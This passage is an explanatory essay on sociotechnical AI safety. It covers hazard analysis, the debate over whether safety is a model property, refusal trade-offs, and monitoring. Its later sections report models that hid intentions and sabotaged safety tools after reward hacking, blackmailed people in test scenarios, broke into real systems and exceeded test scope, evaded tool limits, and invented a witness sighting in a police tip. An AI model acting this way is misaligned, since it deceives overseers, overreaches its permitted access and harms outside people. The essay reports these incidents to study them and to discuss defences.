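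The staff who ran the hiring processes found most of the hazards realistic but corrected some. The analysts had written that nobody at the school was responsible for checking that each step took place. A human resources manager replied that this was her job for professorships, and that an appointment could not go ahead without the required signatures. At the manufacturer, the director responsible for hiring agreed that a CV's layout could sway a reviewer, but rejected the proposed standard application form as too impersonal for the company.

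The study shows that the method can produce a list that practitioners find useful, but not that it makes hiring fairer, because neither organisation had tested the proposed changes. Only three staff members took part, all responsible for the processes being examined, and nobody asked the candidates for their views.

### Missed hazards, added controls and learned models

Any hazard analysis depends on people thinking of the hazards. Two analysts separately examined the hiring processes of a manufacturer and a school before comparing notes. They had both spotted only 7 of the manufacturer's 15 hazards and 6 of the school's 14, and they agreed on the rest after discussion.

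The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. At the manufacturer, one analyst found 9 hazards, including 7 (54%) of the 13 that the other found. If the first analyst also found about 54% of all the hazards, there were about 17, two more than the pair listed. The same calculation for the school gives 16 or 17, compared with 14 listed. The true numbers are probably higher, because the estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to spot, and hazards that two people miss tend to be obscure. Staff at the school mentioned another problem, informal personnel arrangements that never entered the official process and so were not on the analysts' diagram.

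A thorough analysis takes a lot of time. A diagram of an emergency department might contain 30 control actions, each of which could be unsafe in four ways. That gives analysts 120 possibilities to consider, many with several causes, and they need time from nurses and managers to judge them. A large hospital could justify this for a triage tool, but a small employer buying CV software probably could not. Shared lists of common hazards would reduce the work, since eight of the eleven types of hazard that Broccia and colleagues identified appeared in both organisations.

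Acting on the results can also create new dangers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are a normal product of complicated systems, and extra safety devices make a system more complicated. If the hospital added an alarm for every doubtful rating, nurses might soon ignore them all. Leveson answers, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that new controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit description of the system and keep the two consistent. The best remedy is a redesign that removes the hazard. For example, if a doctor saw every patient on arrival, nobody would wait with an unrecognised emergency, but few hospitals have enough doctors to do this.

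Learned models raise a more basic difficulty, because hazard analysis was developed for machines whose engineers had specified in advance what each part should do. An analyst can read the lander's rule for disabling its thrusters and ask when the touchdown signal might be false. The triage model, however, learned its rules from past cases. An analyst can tell that a low rating would be dangerous for someone having a heart attack, but cannot work out from a specification which heart attack patients will get one. Kroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether Leveson's tools need to change for such systems.

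The hospital could avoid part of the problem by assuming that the model may give any patient any rating, and re-checking everyone as often as before. That would be safer, but it would give up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. To relax the rule safely, the hospital would have to test the model to find out how often it goes wrong and for which patients. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor retrained the model, since an update can change the errors without changing the control diagram.

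General-purpose chatbots are harder still to analyse, partly because they have so many uses. Rismani and colleagues add that several organisations may supply different parts of the product. Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed an analysis becomes, the more easily people will mistake passing it for being safe.

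## Whether safety can be a property of a model

A hazard analysis begins with a loss, such as a patient dying in a waiting room, and treats the model as one possible cause, whereas much of the AI industry begins with the model. Before releasing a model, companies try to provoke it into dangerous answers and train it to refuse harmful requests. Policymakers have looked for an amount of training computation above which a model is risky enough to regulate. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that these efforts are limited because, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people will use it.

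Their essay is mainly about *misuse*, which covers students cheating on homework as well as crime. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model usually lacks that information, and an attacker can withhold it.
3. Without the information, a model cannot refuse the harmful requests unless it also refuses harmless ones.
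4. So defences against misuse have to lie mainly outside the model.

### The phishing example

A phishing email tricks people into opening a malicious link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a document, and an honest project manager might ask for exactly the same email. The danger is in the document, which the model never receives.

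Suppose people ask a model for a million emails of this kind, and 1,000 of the requests come from criminals. If the requests look identical, the model can only refuse both kinds at the same rate. To stop 900 of the phishing emails, it would have to refuse 90% of all requests, including 899,100 honest ones. A scanner at the receiving end can check where the link leads. If it catches 90% of phishing emails and blocks one honest email in 1,000, it also stops 900 phishing emails but blocks only 999 honest ones.

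This problem differs from "jailbreaking", in which a user tricks a model into breaking its own rules. Developers may eventually prevent jailbreaks, but the criminal in this example doesn't need one. The essay makes a similar point about disinformation, since someone could ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

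A defence outside the model can still be the developer's job. A company that runs its model on its own computers can review everything an account has asked for, which provides much more evidence than a single request. Suppose a warning sign appears in 1% of an ordinary user's requests and 5% of a criminal's. Over 200 requests, it will typically appear twice for the ordinary user and ten times for the criminal. If the company investigates accounts where it appears seven times or more, it will catch about 87% of the criminals and investigate about 0.4% of the ordinary users. These figures assume that the criminal keeps using one account. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that companies disclosed too little for anyone to judge how well such monitoring worked.

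The second premise is weaker now. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, might build the fake login page, write the email and send it, so it would have all the context it needed to refuse. A criminal could divide the job among several accounts or models, but that takes more work and skill. The essay also reported that, compared with existing tools, openly released models added little to the risk of people finding security flaws automatically. That assessment is a poor guide to the models of 2026, some of which have broken into real systems during tests.

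### When refusing is worth the cost

Narayanan and Kapoor name two exceptions to their rule, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, because the output is a problem however it is used. They originally also listed intimate images made without consent, but later corrected this because a model cannot detect whether the person pictured agreed. A developer can still stop a model from producing any nudes, and they consider that a worthwhile sacrifice.

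The correction suggests a more useful test than whether the harm depends on context. Let *p* be the share of requests of some type that are harmful, *H* the harm that refusing one of them prevents, and *V* the value lost by refusing a harmless one. Refusing every request of that type is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *V*.

For child sexual abuse material there are no harmless requests, so a model should always refuse. For nudes, the value of a harmless request is fairly small, and the harm prevented by refusing a harmful one is large. For business emails, if one request in 1,000 is criminal, refusal is justified only if stopping that request prevents 999 times as much harm as an ordinary email is worth. Refusing also prevents less harm if the criminal can easily get the same thing elsewhere. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to measure *marginal risk*, the risk that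 a model adds to what existing models and other technology already allow.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, while other safety measures belong in the system around it or the place where people use it. He argues that finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either kind of measure are unhelpful.

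Narayanan and Kapoor's title is a claim about what can be safe or unsafe, while O'Keefe's reply addresses the slightly different question of where to put the remedy. These two questions also had different answers in a case of bias, where a heart attack model's fault began with doctors' habits but adding women's records fixed it. A person can agree that a phishing email is harmful only in context and still want models to refuse requests for abuse images, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. They also say that aligning and testing models is not useless. They and O'Keefe still disagree about how often the model is the best place to act, and one general argument cannot settle that.

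A law teacher raised another objection in a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, arguing that people can misuse planes and medicines too, but governments still insist that these products be safe in ordinary and even slightly careless use. This is a fair criticism of the title but less so of the essay, which is mostly about deliberate misuse. Aviation supports both sides, because regulators certify a type of aircraft but assume trained pilots and regular maintenance. Boeing undermined that assumption when it failed to tell pilots how the 737 MAX differed from earlier 737s.

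The United States has tackled intimate images made or shared without consent at several stages, from model training to distribution. In 2024, AI developers voluntarily promised the government to remove nude images from the training data of certain models and to test for abusive outputs. Payment companies promised to help cut off businesses that sell such images, and Microsoft promised a pilot to remove from its search results copies of images that victims had reported. The federal Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove an image when the person in it notifies them.

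Each of these organisations can do something the others cannot. A developer can stop its model from making a new image, but deleting one that is already spreading is up to the platform, which may need the victim to say that she never agreed to it. Policymakers who start with a particular harm and list everyone able to interrupt it will often list the model's developer, but seldom only the developer. If they start with the model's capabilities, they may overlook the payment companies.

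### Incentives, power and extinction

Other writers apply the same reasoning to AI safety as a whole. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, published an editorial in *Science* called "AI Safety on Whose Terms?". In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarizes it as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for studying AI's risks within the broader systems that AI is part of.

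Lazar wanted technical research to continue. In November 2023 he helped organise a meeting that brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and ethics (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Afterwards, according to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he said that the best hope lay in combining deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

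Roel Dobbe, who co-wrote the comparison of AI safety problems with the Uber and Tesla crashes, goes further in a statement published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. He writes that "a 'safe frontier model' is an oxymoron" and that the most advanced models are unsafe by design. In a 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, he objected to treating safety as something an AI system has when it avoids harmful outputs, because that describes a model's reliability rather than safety.

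Dobbe is right about that distinction, but "unsafe by design" does not follow from it, because if safety depends on the whole system, danger does too. A museum would run very little risk if it used an advanced model to suggest photograph captions and had a curator check each one. Dobbe's argument shows only that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe for every use, which does not make it unsafe in all of them.

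Safety engineers also disagree about how much of society to include in their assessments. *Risk of What* supports extending safety assessments of AI to psychological harm, but not to systemic harm in general. If assessments covered all systemic harm, engineers would have to guard against a vast range of bad outcomes, which their methods for identifying and measuring risks could not handle. This is a good reason to give some systemic effects to regulators or economists instead of the team assessing a product.

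Some researchers reach a social view of safety because they worry about human extinction. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort research problems by the number of people and AI systems involved. In the simplest case, one person delegates a task to one system, and in the hardest, many people delegate to many systems that affect one another. *ARCHES* questions whether solving the simplest case is enough.

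In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) explained the difficulty as one of incentives. A company might be able to make $1 billion from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The company gets the money, and nearly all of the risk falls on other people, which economists call an *externality*. Krueger added that if systems like this exist, everyone will probably die very quickly. The incentive problem exists even with one such system, but if the risks are independent, it would take about 693,000 of them to make extinction as likely as not.

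Krueger also thinks that partial progress on alignment could increase the danger. Nobody wants to deploy an agent that ignores instructions, but one that usually follows them is valuable, so companies will deploy it widely before anyone can show that it is trustworthy. He calls this the "ditch of danger". It resembles the invented hospital, where a better triage tool led managers to cut back on re-checks and more patients came to harm. This is a risk of alignment research, not an inevitable result, because it depends on how companies respond to improvements.

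Andrew Critch later argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical field is bound to help humanity, including technical alignment, and criticised researchers who hope to find one. An AI that faithfully obeys its user could, for example, help that user build a more dangerous AI. One might answer that alignment succeeded in this case and the user was the problem, but that disagreement is partly about words. Either way, a researcher who wants to reduce the risk has to predict who will use the work and how, as Critch advises.

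Such arguments have brought the two camps closer. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer et al., 2025), whose authors include Krueger and the alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna, acknowledges past conflict over priorities and solutions but finds that both sides want much the same outcomes from AI. It proposes research that treats AI as part of larger systems while keeping the existing safety agenda.

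### Tendencies that travel with the model

The argument from misuse assumes that the danger comes from a person, but an agent can also cause harm nobody asked for. Training may, for instance, leave it with a tendency to deceive its users or work around restrictions. Every hospital, bank and software company that installs the agent will then get the same tendency. An agent that sabotaged supervision whenever it could would be dangerous almost anywhere, and it would be odd to blame each setting separately.

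A tendency can belong to a thing even if its effects depend on the surroundings. A wine glass is fragile even in a padded box. The box affects whether the glass breaks, but the fragility belongs to the glass, and a manufacturer can reduce it. Similarly, a deceptive agent is still deceptive when a company keeps it away from anything important.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for this objection, since they expect the argument to apply less strongly to accidents and to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Their second premise often fails in such cases, because an agent that invents a test result already has the information it needs to report the result honestly.

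A model's tendencies also affect how well outside defences work. Suppose a monitoring program misses 5% of an agent's harmful actions when the agent leaves its records intact, but 50% when the agent hides what it did. A company then cannot judge how well the monitor will work without knowing how likely the model is to hide its actions.

A fault in one part of a model's training can affect how it behaves in quite different situations. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a paper on reward hacking that Anthropic published in November 2025. An experimental model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The researchers set up the experiment to study this problem, so the results do not show how common such behaviour is in released products.

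### Whether good training carries over

If bad behaviour can spread in this way, good behaviour might too. Anthropic tested this after earlier Claude models blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company came to believe the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and that the company said newer models no longer do it.

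In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell almost to zero in a test where they faced a fictional dilemma themselves, even though advising someone is a very different task from acting. Stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

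This is good evidence that a developer can change a model in ways that carry over from one kind of situation to another. It also shows that test scores can mislead, because the models trained on cases similar to the original test would have looked safer than they were to anyone who had only that test.

Later work has been less encouraging than the progress on blackmail. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described four further kinds of failure, including cases where an agent altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on its behalf. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models reports that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

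Lindsey's statement, a summary of experience, is compatible with the results of the particular experiments that Kutasov and colleagues ran. Some training carries over and a lot of it does not. This weakens the idea that a model has one fixed character across all settings. A model may be honest when advising a patient and dishonest when it is stuck on a programming task. Both tendencies would still be properties of the model, but a developer could not infer one from the other and would have to test for each. Even research on the model itself therefore gives some support for evaluations in realistic settings.

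Such tests may also show only how a model behaves in tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model's responses often included remarks that it was probably in a test, so Anthropic did not trust them to represent how it would behave in a real situation of that kind.

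### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several tests accidentally provided evidence about real situations. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Because of a misunderstanding, the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

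The misunderstanding explains how the models could reach real systems, but not fully what they did there. Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer to one of them, Claude Mythos 5, that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned, while noting that they kept working on the exercise they had been given, hid no evidence and sometimes tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The tendency to take offensive actions therefore persisted when it was clearer that the targets were real, but it may depend on the instruction to attack.

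A second case separates access from behaviour more clearly. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, as it usually did then, and that the test ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on models for general release. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

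Without internet access, none of the 43 runs could have affected outsiders. But access alone was not enough to cause the problem, because the same model had the same access in the other 34 runs and did nothing similar. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate of the problem could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests, which removes the opportunity for this behavior but does not change the model's tendency toward it.

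Anthropic also made changes of this sort. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also reviewed recent internal tests and found several environments it had misconfigured. Models had exploited these mistakes, but without breaking into any outside systems.

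### The false murder tip

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, most from less extreme work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity tests.

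The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that had recognised its tests. On 18 July, during an automated exercise, it was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performing them. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission, which included "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page gave no description of a suspect.

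| | What happened | What could have prevented or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | It invented a sighting and submitted it to the police | Training that made it less likely to fabricate evidence |
| Its instructions and access | It worked on live pages under rules against logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not against submitting forms | Copies of web pages, or a block on submitting forms |
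| Anthropic's monitoring | The police learned of the tip on 7 October | An alert whenever a model submits a form |
| The police website | It marked the tip as spam and did not forward it | Nothing further, in this case |

Anyone who tells a model to think of a task for a page with a tip form, and then do it, should expect it to submit a tip. The invented sighting is harder to excuse, because no one told the model to lie to the police, and it could have left the form alone or written that the message was a test. Better instructions would have prevented this incident, but a model that will make up a witness statement could also cause trouble in a law office or an insurance company.

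According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. Persistence does not seem to explain the murder tip, since no restriction stood in the way. If it doesn't, training Claude to stop at restrictions might prevent most of the reported cases without making a tip like this one less likely.

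The delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which the police called "unacceptable", was a separate failure. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. Once the model had sent the tip, only people and monitoring systems at the company could have shortened the delay. The consequences were small because the spam filter caught the tip. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defence outside the model. Otherwise, detectives could have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

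In response, Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. OpenAI also combined training with external controls for agents that work for a long time without supervision. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour aligned for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done so far and can pause the work and alert the user.

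Cutting off an agent's internet access is a good remedy in tests but is seldom possible in a product. Suppose an agent tries to get around a restriction in 2% of 10,000 runs, or 200 times. In a company's tests, only one run in ten has live internet access, and monitoring stops half of the attempts in those runs, so 10 affect real websites. A travel company then uses the same agent to book flights, which requires live access in every run. With the same monitoring, 100 attempts get through. To get back to 10, the developer would have to reduce how often the agent tries from 2% of runs to 0.2%, or the monitoring would have to stop 95% of attempts.
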